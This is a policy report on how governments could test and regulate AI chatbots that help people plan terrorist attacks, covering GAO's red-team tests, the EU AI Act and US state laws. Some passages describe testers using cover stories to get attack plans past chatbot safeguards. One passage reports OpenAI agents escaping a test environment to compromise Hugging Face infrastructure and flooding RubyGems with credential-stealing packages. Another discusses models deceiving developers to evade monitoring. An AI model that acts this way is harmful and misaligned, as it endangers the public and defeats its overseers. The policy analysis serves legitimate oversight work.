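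According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), one company reviewed the more than 300 prompts that GAO had sent it and classed a third of the results as harmless answers, a third as refusals and a third as redirections towards something safer. "We got the nefarious information that we were after," said Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, even though the company's count suggests that its safeguards worked very well. A regulator should therefore judge a test mainly by what the tester obtained, not by the number of refusals.

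GAO made observations but no recommendations. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, all replied that they test their systems continually and had improved them since the spring. Only another round of tests could confirm the improvements. Anthropic said it uses several layers of safeguards because it designs them "on the assumption that any single protection can be defeated". That is sound engineering, but the layers together failed in these tests.

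Anthropic also objected to the comparison between models, FedScoop reports. The objection is reasonable, because one run per platform, split between two scenarios, cannot produce a ranking, and GAO withheld which platform gave which plan. The tests show that a determined user could get a usable plan from each of the four services at that time, but not how often such a user would succeed or how many would give up after the first refusal. Claude also failed here, despite ranking among the safest models in the benchmark, so a good score on single questions is weak evidence of how a model will respond to a persistent user.

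### Ten chatbots and 153 novices

Researchers from CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested ten popular chatbots by posing as users who showed an interest in violence. They based their scenarios on kinds of attack that have happened in the United States and Europe, including school shootings and stabbings, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*.

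According to a summary by Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European online-safety programme, eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of the tests. Perplexity and Meta AI helped in nearly every test. Claude did best, refusing once the violent intent became apparent.

This design comes closest to the invented case. The user lets his intention slip and then asks practical questions, and the researchers check whether the chatbot connects the two. The design also covers violence with any motive, so the test doesn't depend on whether a school shooting counts as terrorism. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* described the results as surprising but limited in scope and statistical rigour. Much of the help was information such as maps and shopping details, which a search engine also provides. The results are therefore good evidence of whether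 chatbots will help someone plan an attack, but poor evidence of how much more an attacker could do with that help.

DeepSeek's chatbot ended a conversation about choosing rifles with "Happy (and safe) shooting!", Security Management reports. A search engine might have listed the same rifles, but it would not have encouraged the user, so comparing the chatbot's information with search results would miss this difference. Encouragement may matter more than any fact in the answer to someone who is still undecided, and none of these tests measured its effect.

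The strongest evidence on uplift itself comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe an eight-week trial in a real laboratory with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned participants to a control group that relied on the internet or a group with models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models, then worked alone on five tasks that together represent a standard genetics procedure.

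The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous biology questions. This largely kept refusals from affecting the results, so the experiment tested whether a cooperative model helps a beginner do lab work. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in completing a core set of the tasks.

That result shows a limit of tests that only grade text, because a person can still contaminate the sample when a model has explained the procedure well. But it does not show that the uplift was zero, for the same reason that the invented trial with 150 people settled so little. It is also weak evidence about conventional attacks, many of which need far less manual skill. The trial used models from mid-2025 and its results appeared in February 2026. Developers have since released much more capable models. A regulator that waited for such a trial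 before every release would often be judging a model that most users had already abandoned.

Nobody can run an equivalent trial on attacks, because it would mean training 150 novices to commit one. A regulator could instead ask volunteers to write plans for attacking a fictional target, give half of them a model and half a search engine, and have police specialists grade the plans without knowing which tool each volunteer had used. This would add the control group that GAO's method lacked. The trial would still assess only written plans, and the organisers would have to screen the volunteers and keep the plans secure.

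### What American policy requires

No federal law requires developers to run any of these tests. An executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies until 1 August to adopt a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. It also told them to create a classified process for measuring advanced cyber capabilities, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Because the process measures only cyber capabilities, a model could be very good at helping someone plan a shooting without reaching that level.

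The government's main testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. By July 2026 it had announced voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks. Microsoft's agreements with CAISI and its British counterpart also cover areas such as criminal misuse, though Heath found no sign that they treat extremism as a distinct threat. Research has a similar focus. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, makes nine predictions about the first major attack, all about cyber, biological or chemical terrorism.

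Under a voluntary agreement, a company can hand over an unreleased model without arguing about legal powers, and government testers can learn what works before Congress writes it into law. But the company can also exclude a subject from testing or leave the agreement. CAISI's announced partners did not include Meta or DeepSeek, whose chatbots former Boko Haram members said they had used.

In June 2026 the US government took a more forceful step, temporarily imposing export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Heath found no documented case of the United States or an EU country using such controls on a model because of terrorism.

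The only bill that explicitly addresses the subject, the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, was still a proposal when Heath wrote in August 2026, and it would require yearly threat assessments rather than tests. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The assessments could still help a testing programme, because test writers need to know what terrorists actually ask models. Hassan may have more influence on what comes next, because she is expected to lead the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress and responded to GAO's findings by urging Congress to act.

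Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a much broader law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The law would require developers of the most advanced models to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

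Evaluators inside a company could inspect things that GAO's testers could not, such as how quickly the monitoring team notices a suspicious account. A waiting period would also leave time for a terrorism test. But these proposals mainly address the speed of frontier progress, and someone planning a conventional attack does not need the newest model. Outside testing under such a law would miss the weaknesses that GAO found unless Congress included conventional attacks in its scope. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they bind. That charge would carry some weight if the law required tests that only the largest developers could afford.

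### Designing a testing duty

A better duty would require a cheap test of every widely used model and expensive trials only for the few that give cause for concern. There is a precedent in the European Union's AI Act, which already requires evaluations of the most capable models, though not for terrorism as a separate risk.

A public institute such as CAISI should own the test and commission counter-terrorism specialists to write it, because developers who write their own tests will tend to choose questions their safeguards already handle. Specialists have interests too. Tech Against Terrorism, for example, offers to help developers build its taxonomy into their testing, and would gain influence if its benchmark became the legal standard. Using several suppliers would reduce the influence of any one of them. The institute should also keep some questions secret and replace them regularly,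 because a developer can train a model to refuse a known list without making it any safer. The regulator should choose who runs the test, since a tester that depends on developers for business has a reason to be lenient.

Testers should make each request with different stated purposes, as in the benchmark, and in several languages, which the pilot did not attempt. Some should keep trying after a refusal, as GAO did, and continue for days rather than hours. Others should work as a team across several accounts, as Boko Haram's units did.

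The threshold should account for repeated attempts, which a simple refusal rate does not. If a model gives a seriously harmful answer to one attempt in 100, a user who makes 100 separate attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 attempts without a serious failure. An attacker may be willing to try that many times, so the test should also record how many attempts he can make before the company notices him, and whether he can then open another account.

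The consequences could then increase with the severity of what the testers obtain:

| Result | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Persistent testers get little beyond what a web search provides | Publish a summary and release the model |
| Testers get usable help with a conventional attack | Repair the safeguards and pass a retest before release, or within 30 days if the model is already in use |
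| Testers often get help before monitoring notices them | Improve the monitoring and repeat that part of the test |
| Testers get accurate help towards a mass-casualty weapon | Tell the regulator at once, withhold the capability and pay for an independent uplift trial |
| An open-weight model gives such help once testers remove its safeguards | Delay publication while the regulator compares it with models already available |

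The 30 days are illustrative, but the second and fourth rows differ deliberately. Much of the information needed for ordinary attacks is already public, and blocking a model that millions of people use would be far more disruptive than repairing it. A delay is easier to justify for mass-casualty weapons. A model should pass the uplift trial in the mass-casualty row only if the upper end of the trial's confidence interval falls below a limit set in advance. With a small trial, the interval would be wide and the model would probably fail, so the developer would have a reason to recruit enough people.

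Models should be tested before release and again after any major change to the model or its safeguards. A service that stays online should also be retested about every six months, and whenever a serious incident suggests that the last test missed something. GAO ran its tests in spring and published the results in November. By then all four companies could say their products had changed, and readers had no way to check that claim, which a scheduled retest would have resolved.

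### Dangerous findings and refused researchers

A serious objection to publishing the results is that they could help terrorists choose a chatbot. Boko Haram's units, for example, would have needed less trial and error if they had had a ranking of models by how readily they help plan attacks. GAO addressed this by redacting the details, withholding which platform produced which plan, and sharing its findings with the companies when they asked. That protected the public, but it also prevented customers and legislators from holding any particular company responsible.

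As a compromise, a regulator could handle terrorism test results the way security researchers usually handle software flaws. They tell the company privately, give it a set time to repair the flaw and then publish. The regulator would first notify only the developer. After a retest, it would publish the company's name, the version tested, the number of attempts, broad results and whether the repair had worked. It would keep the prompts, the answers and the methods for getting past safeguards secret. If the company failed to repair the weakness in time, the regulator would still name it but leave out the category in which it failed.

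Classifying everything, as the executive order does for cyber benchmarks, would be safer in one respect, but it would also prevent outside experts from finding mistakes in the method. Without knowing the pass rule, for example, they could not have seen how little they could infer about the failure rate from October's three in five. A regulator can publish the grading rules without publishing the questions.

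The other objection is that a stricter model would also turn away people with legitimate reasons to ask. Suppose 10,000 users in a year tell a chatbot that they are researching terrorist attacks, and five of them are lying because they are planning one. Refusing everybody would deny help to those five, but also to 9,995 historians, journalists, students and security staff. Walsh told FedScoop that working out the motive behind a question is "currently beyond this technology", and people cannot do it reliably either.

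A test that rewarded only refusals would push developers to make models that refuse legitimate requests too. So the test should include legitimate requests that resemble the harmful ones and count wrongful refusals against the model. Graders could also consider how much detail an answer gives. A scholar of a bombing campaign needs to know who carried it out, why, and how the authorities responded, and a model can explain all of that without giving instructions for building the bombs. The few researchers who need more could get fuller access if a university or employer vouched for them, although this would disadvantage freelance journalists and independent scholars.

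Better safeguards might still refuse some people with good reasons for asking. Those refusals are justified for instructions on mass-casualty weapons, because few people need such instructions and a single mistake could do enormous harm. They usually aren't justified for questions about a city's crowded places or the history of an extremist movement, so the pass mark should be lower for those questions.

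In the invented case, this duty would have helped most during the first three weeks. Testers would probably have tried the researcher story before the man did, and the company would have had to make it less effective. Once he moved to an open-weight model on a rented server, the chatbot company's test results would have made no difference. The company might have scored well on detection, because its monitoring flagged him and its staff closed his account, but nothing in the test would have made them call the police.

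## The European Union's AI Act: required risk assessment and incident reports

Government testing is voluntary for American developers, but the European Union's AI Act requires the developer of a highly capable model to evaluate it, reduce its most serious risks and report certain harms. A developer that fails to do so can be fined. The Act, a regulation, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It covers a death in a terrorist attack more clearly than the risk of such an attack, so a developer may have to report an attack even if it was not required to test its model for that risk.

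### How the Act reaches a large model

The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it has its headquarters, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. In a history of such legal definitions for Aspen Digital, Lenhart, Adams and colleagues explain that this category was added late. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021 for AI systems with a specific purpose. After ChatGPT appeared, negotiators had to add models that could be used for almost anything, and this late addition still causes problems in the rules on incident reports.

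The Act's requirements for a model depend largely on its training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that generates language normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. Its developer must then mainly produce documents, including technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. At 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times as much, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the Commission.

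Article 55 of the Act imposes four further duties. The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking its safeguards; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office; and protect the model and its hardware against theft and intrusion. These duties also apply to open-weight models in this class.

Lenhart and colleagues report two criticisms of the compute threshold: better data or design can make a model more capable without more compute, and a developer may aim to stay just under the threshold instead of making its model safer. Scholars also argue that some risks, including content that inspires physical harm, come with general-purpose models of every size. This last argument is strong for conventional attacks, which don't require the newest model. Still, the threshold is easy to apply because every developer knows how much compute it used,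 and it probably covers the models behind the most popular chatbots.

### Dates, fines and the 2026 amendments

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of models released before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

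Legislators amended the Act just before those powers began. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most duties for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. It left Article 55 and the definition of a serious incident unchanged. It also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose developer built the underlying model, so the Office oversees both ChatGPT and the models behind it.

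The same amendments banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban can cover a system built for other purposes if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Legislators did not write a similar rule for attack planning. Such a rule would have been harder to draft, because sexual images of children are unlawful in almost any context, while nearly everyone who asks for a station's floor plan has a harmless reason.

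*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a second text from July 2026, governs how the European Commission examines models. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights (its trained parameters) and hosting infrastructure, including every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. The Commission can therefore keep its questions private and also examine the inside of the model, whereas GAO's covert testers had only the access that customers have.

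In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It needs evidence of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and a preliminary finding that the developer has infringed the Act. Even with evidence that a chatbot helps people plan attacks, the Commission would have to identify a duty that the developer had broken, such as the duty to assess a risk it should have recognised as systemic.

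### The code of practice and its four named risks

Article 55 doesn't specify which risks to test for or how. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, fill in the detail with ten safety and security commitments. The companies that have signed the code include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

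Signing the code is voluntary, and a company may show that it complies with the Act in some other way. Following the code does not legally prove compliance, because the 2026 amendments describe such codes as having "limited legal effect". According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, by the research organisation the Institute for Law and AI, the Commission has indicated that it will focus on whether signatories keep to the code, which gives the code more weight in practice.

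Every signatory must assess four named risks:

- **CBRN:** the model makes it significantly easier to develop or use such weapons, or makes an attack with them significantly worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

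Heath says the first category includes high-yield explosives, but the code's list does not mention explosives. A homemade bomb, one of the two scenarios in GAO's tests, is therefore not a named risk. The harmful manipulation category concerns large populations and powerful people, so it might cover a terrorist group's mass propaganda campaign but probably not a chatbot that encourages one angry man.

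### Whether conventional terrorism could enter by another route

Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond those four. They first list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. In doing so, they must consider past incidents, near misses and relevant information that the AI Office sends them or publishes. They then analyse the nature and sources of each risk on the list and decide which ones are systemic.

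Conventional terrorism easily qualifies as a candidate for systemic risk, because it threatens public security and the code's examples include risks from "illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising, or false content". To count as systemic, however, a risk must have three essential characteristics.

The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market. Under the Act's definition, that impact can come from reasonably foreseeable harm to public security, so terrorist killings could meet the test. The impact is better judged by all the attacks that a widely used model might assist than by a single attack, which a developer could argue is too small if it kills six people.

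The impact must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model. Conventional terrorism can plausibly meet this condition. A cover story that defeats a model's safeguards may work in every chatbot that relies on them, although some businesses will have added their own filters.

The remaining requirement, that the risk be "specific to" high-impact capabilities, is the hardest to meet. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer can argue that small models, search engines and old manuals also help people plan shootings, so the risk isn't specific to its own product. Boko Haram's units got help from chatbots that are now several generations old, which gives that argument some support. Lenhart and colleagues call the phrase "specific to" vague and report that participants in drafting the code argued over whether it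 covers harms that older technology also causes.

One could reasonably reply that GAO's concern was that chatbots turned scattered public information into a viable plan within hours, and a more capable model should do that better. Samwald and colleagues list long-horizon planning among the capabilities that can give rise to systemic risk, along with CBRN capabilities and "other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities". They also treat it as a sign of systemic risk when a few people can cause disproportionate harm, a description that fits terrorism well. But such signs only contribute to the assessment and can't replace an essential characteristic.

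This procedure therefore allows a developer to treat conventional terrorism as a systemic risk, but the developer can also make a reasonable argument for excluding it. The developer decides first and must describe its reasoning to the AI Office, which would at least reveal whether it had considered such attacks. The Office could send every signatory GAO's findings and the results of the terrorism benchmark. Signatories would have to take these into account, but could still conclude that the risk was not systemic.

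Even if a developer did include it, the developer could treat it less strictly than CBRN weapons. For a named risk, the developer must set measurable tiers, defined by what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. For any other risk, the developer may choose different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

### What happens before release

Once a developer has identified a systemic risk, it must write scenarios of how the harm might happen, test the model and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. Several of the testing rules would work well for assessing terrorism risks. Testers must be at least as skilled at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it, which would include organised groups such as Boko Haram's AI units. Testers should also have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what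 the model can do.

Independent outsiders who don't depend on the developer financially must evaluate the model alongside the developer's own staff. Samwald and colleagues suggest that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. After release, the developer must give other independent researchers free access to the model. It may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and it normally may not delay their findings by more than 30 business days. A regulator would not get this cooperation if it relied only on covert tests.

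Developers can skip outside evaluation if they search early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and find none. They can also skip it if they show that the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an existing one for the risk in question. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenario, score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and have no known feature that would materially increase the risk. This second exemption makes sense for a small, cheap version of a model that has already passed, but a more capable successor will rarely qualify.

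The comparison is less reassuring when the older model never went through the full process itself. A model that was on the market before the code appeared in July 2025 can still serve as the safe reference, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The chatbots that advised Boko Haram in 2023 and 2024 ran on models released before the code. Juelich's interviews might provide such grounds, but only if the developer had already accepted conventional attacks as a systemic risk.

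The developer must then apply safeguards that can withstand attempts to defeat them, and may release the model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable with a margin for error. By the date of release, it must send the AI Office a Model Report justifying that judgement. The report includes all relevant test results, a description of the safeguards and their limitations, any available reports from outside evaluators, and at least five random samples of testers' questions and the model's answers from each evaluation. If the Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one. For its most capable models, the developer must usually update the report every six months.

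The developer decides whether to release the model and does not need a licence, but the AI Office can intervene if it disagrees. This avoids delaying every release while officials read hundreds of pages, but it leaves the first judgement to the company that wants to sell the model.

### When a death becomes a reportable incident

The Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four kinds of harm: death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches and sets a deadline for each kind of harm:

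| What the model directly or indirectly led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The time to report starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, not when the harm occurs. The code requires a report even without proof if the company suspects a causal link "with reasonable likelihood". The company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and send a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must explain, among other things, what the user typed, what the model answered and which safeguards failed. Filing a report is not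 an admission of wrongdoing.

LawAI argues that the duty to report depends on the definition of a serious incident, which legislators wrote for AI systems and did not adapt when they added the rules on models. Its main example is a July 2026 cyberattack in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a large model host. Nobody died and nothing was physically damaged. Since "property" in the definition appears to mean physical objects, OpenAI did not have to report the attack on a literal reading. It reported the attack anyway, but did not report an incident two months earlier, in which its AI agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

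The Commission's guidelines and the code both treat serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable, but neither is binding. LawAI therefore wants regulators and courts to interpret the definition according to its purpose, which is to keep the AI Office informed about systemic risks as they materialise.

That approach could leave some terrorist attacks unreported. A killing meets the literal definition, since death is the first harm listed and the Act doesn't require it to result from a systemic risk. But if reporting is meant to track systemic risks, a developer that left conventional attacks out of its risk assessment could argue that it doesn't have to report a shooting. That argument should fail, because a purposive reading can fill a gap in the wording but is a poor reason to ignore the word "death". A sentence in the Commission's guidelines would remove the doubt.

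The causal link is a more serious difficulty. "Indirectly" means that the model need not be the main cause, as LawAI also points out, but it must still have contributed something. An attack would hardly qualify if the killer used a chatbot to check train times, and should qualify if the killer used it to choose a target and a method, but many cases will fall in between. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on serious incidents that September, but it covers only high-risk systems, not the duty on general-purpose models. The reporting template that followed in November sets out fields to fill in, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, but a list of fields doesn't settle how much the model must have contributed.

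A developer does not necessarily have to file an incident report about a foiled plot. The code treats the plot as a near miss. The developer may have to revisit its risk assessment, and it must mention the near miss if it is part of a pattern connected to a later serious incident. LawAI argues that developers should report near misses that reveal a material increase in systemic risk. It also suggests protecting companies from sanctions over what they report, as aviation regulators do. Both ideas would help prevent terrorism. Police who arrest a plotter before an attack can question him and read his phone, so a developer may learn more about its safeguards from a failed attack than from a successful one.

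### Should the code name terrorism?

The first argument for leaving terrorism off the list is that specialists who spend time on conventional attacks have less time for engineered pathogens. Every named risk requires its own tiers, scenarios, tests and qualified outside evaluators, who are so scarce that the code provides for developers who can't find any. The AI Office is under pressure too. The July 2026 amendments require that it receive adequate resources, which suggests there were worries about its capacity.

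Planning a terrorist attack is already a crime in EU member states under other laws, and an EU rule requires platforms to remove terrorist content within one hour of receiving a removal order.

Heath argues that terrorism should have its own category because it spans CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Heath suggests Europol's Internet Referral Unit as a model for the permanent staff this category would need inside the AI Office.

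Heath's argument is stronger for conventional attacks that fit none of the risk categories than for terrorism that overlaps with other risks, because a good evaluation of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks already covers a terrorist who wants a pathogen. Criminal law punishes people who plot conventional attacks, and removal orders deal with published material, but neither requires a developer to test what its chatbot will tell someone in private.

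Any new category added to the code should cover help with planning lethal attacks on people, whatever the motive. It need not require as many resources as the CBRN category, because a benchmark and a few weeks of persistent testing would find most of the weaknesses that GAO found. Without changing the code, the AI Office could start by sending signatories the existing evidence and asking any that left such attacks out to explain why. If they all replied that the risk was not specific to advanced models, legislators would have good reason to amend the Act, as they did for sexual images.

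### The invented case under the Act

If the attack had happened in an EU country, and the chatbot's developer had trained its model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and signed the code of practice, the developer would have had several duties before release. It would have had to notify the Commission, assess the four named risks, consider others, bring in outside evaluators and send the AI Office its Model Report. It would have had to test whether the model would help someone plan a conventional attack only if it had concluded that this risk was systemic. It could have met every commitment without anyone testing how the model answered questions like the attacker's when the user claimed to be a researcher.

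The Act made little difference during the three weeks of conversations. The company had to monitor how people were using its model, and it noticed the user. His getting past the safeguards was not a serious incident, because nobody had yet been harmed. The code also did not require the company to tell the police when it banned him. If police had arrested him for another reason the day before the attack, the company would still have had no separate incident to report.

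The company probably has to report the six deaths. Its model gave the attacker some help planning, and "indirectly" is broad enough to include help that he later supplemented from another source. The company could object that he finished his plan with a different model and would have attacked anyway. That might persuade a court that its chatbot was not the decisive cause, but the code requires only a reasonable suspicion that the model contributed. The company would have a better case for not reporting if the chatbot gave him only general background. A single report to the AI Office and, where applicable, national regulators would cover all six deaths.

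The developer of the open-weight model would have to submit the same report if it had signed the code and its model was also in the systemic-risk class. But it would have no record of his conversations, and might learn of them only if investigators examined the rented server and told the developer what they found.

The chatbot company has the records, but it must first realise that the killer was its customer. The code requires signatories to review police and media reports for signs of serious incidents, so someone at the company should compare the attacker's name with the list of banned accounts. If he had signed up under a false name, the company might never make the connection, in which case the ten-day reporting period would not start.

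## California, New York and Illinois: laws limited to catastrophic harm

Under EU law, a developer may have to file an incident report after a single death. The United States Congress has passed no equivalent, and the three states with their own laws, California, New York and Illinois, set a much higher threshold. California's law covers only incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, and that have one of a few listed causes. Those causes do not include helping someone plan a conventional attack, however many people it kills.

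### What SB 53 asks of developers

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

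A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, reduces the danger, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased weights and responds to incidents. It must review the framework every year. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months by default, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

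SB 53 lets the company decide most of what its framework contains. The company must describe its approach to outside testing, for example, but it doesn't have to hire a tester, and no test result would automatically stop a release. It must, however, follow the framework it publishes. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its framework, misleads the public about it or fails to report an incident.

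A company that makes more commitments therefore has more that it could break. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says that OpenAI committed to publishing certain risk assessments and did not publish them for its latest models. This may have violated SB 53, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this light approach. Legislating too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting leaves the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease that dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that later laws can draw on. However, the law produces evidence only about the risks it covers, which limits its use for counter-terrorism.

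### What counts as a catastrophe

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm above the casualty or damage threshold, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight, either in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
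- evade the control of its developer or user.

Information from a model doesn't count if people can get it in a "substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. This is close to the idea of uplift. Within hours, GAO's testers obtained attack plans that combined scattered facts but contained no new information. A developer and the attorney general could disagree about whether such a plan counts if every fact in it was public but the plan itself wasn't.

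Companies must report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve actual harm: death or injury from unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and any harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises. The fourth, which does not require harm, is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

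A frontier developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The 24-hour rule is much narrower than a duty to warn the police about a dangerous user. It applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident, and a customer planning a shooting is not one, even if he means to act tomorrow. Except in the case of a deceptive model, somebody must already have suffered harm before the rule applies, so it would mostly help where the danger continues after the first people are harmed.

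### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose the hypothetical attack happens in California and the chatbot's developer is large enough for all of SB 53 to apply. The table shows whether the developer would have to file a report, and what would happen if the facts were different.

| Facts | Report under SB 53? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Six people die in a conventional attack | No | Too few victims, and no listed cause |
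| The same attack kills 60 | No | Still no listed cause |
| A CBRN weapon kills six and seriously injures ten | Probably not | A listed cause, but only 16 victims |
| A CBRN weapon kills six and seriously injures 50 | Yes, if the model gave expert-level help that public sources did not offer in similar form | A listed cause and 56 victims |
| He plans a conventional attack with a stolen copy of a frontier model, and six people die | Probably | Theft of weights that results in death counts, with no minimum number of victims |

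A higher death toll does not by itself create a duty. If the man carried out the attack himself with a conventional weapon, the developer would have nothing to report under SB 53, even if the attack killed 500 people.

The third row is less certain than it looks. A company must report harm from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", and one could argue that a weapon capable of killing hundreds was such a risk even if it killed only six. Courts must also interpret SB 53 broadly to achieve its purposes, which supports that argument. But the definition sets a threshold of more than 50 casualties, and a developer facing a fine would surely cite it.

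The developer must report the six deaths if the man used a stolen copy of the model, but not if he got identical help from weights that the developer published. This distinction makes sense in a law about how well companies guard their models, but much less sense if the state wants to learn how attackers use them. Even with stolen weights, the developer could argue that the deaths did not "result" from the theft because the man could have used another model.

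SB 53 would not help an employee who thought the company was wrong to keep quiet about the man. It protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed who is eligible, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Eligible staff can report violations of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. A moderator who reviewed the man's account might not be eligible, and the man's plan was neither a catastrophic risk nor a violation by the company. California's general whistleblower law might still protect the moderator.

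### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite much of it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the lawyers Pozza, Scott and White.

Descriptions of the RAISE Act's earlier text are now misleading. One version set fines starting at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the final figures are $1 million and $3 million, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The amendments also define large developers by revenue instead of computing, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. Negotiators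 dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Illinois went further than California or New York on audits. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026, will require large developers to hire an independent third party to check their compliance every year from 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The duty to have a safety framework also starts in 2028, a year after the law takes effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

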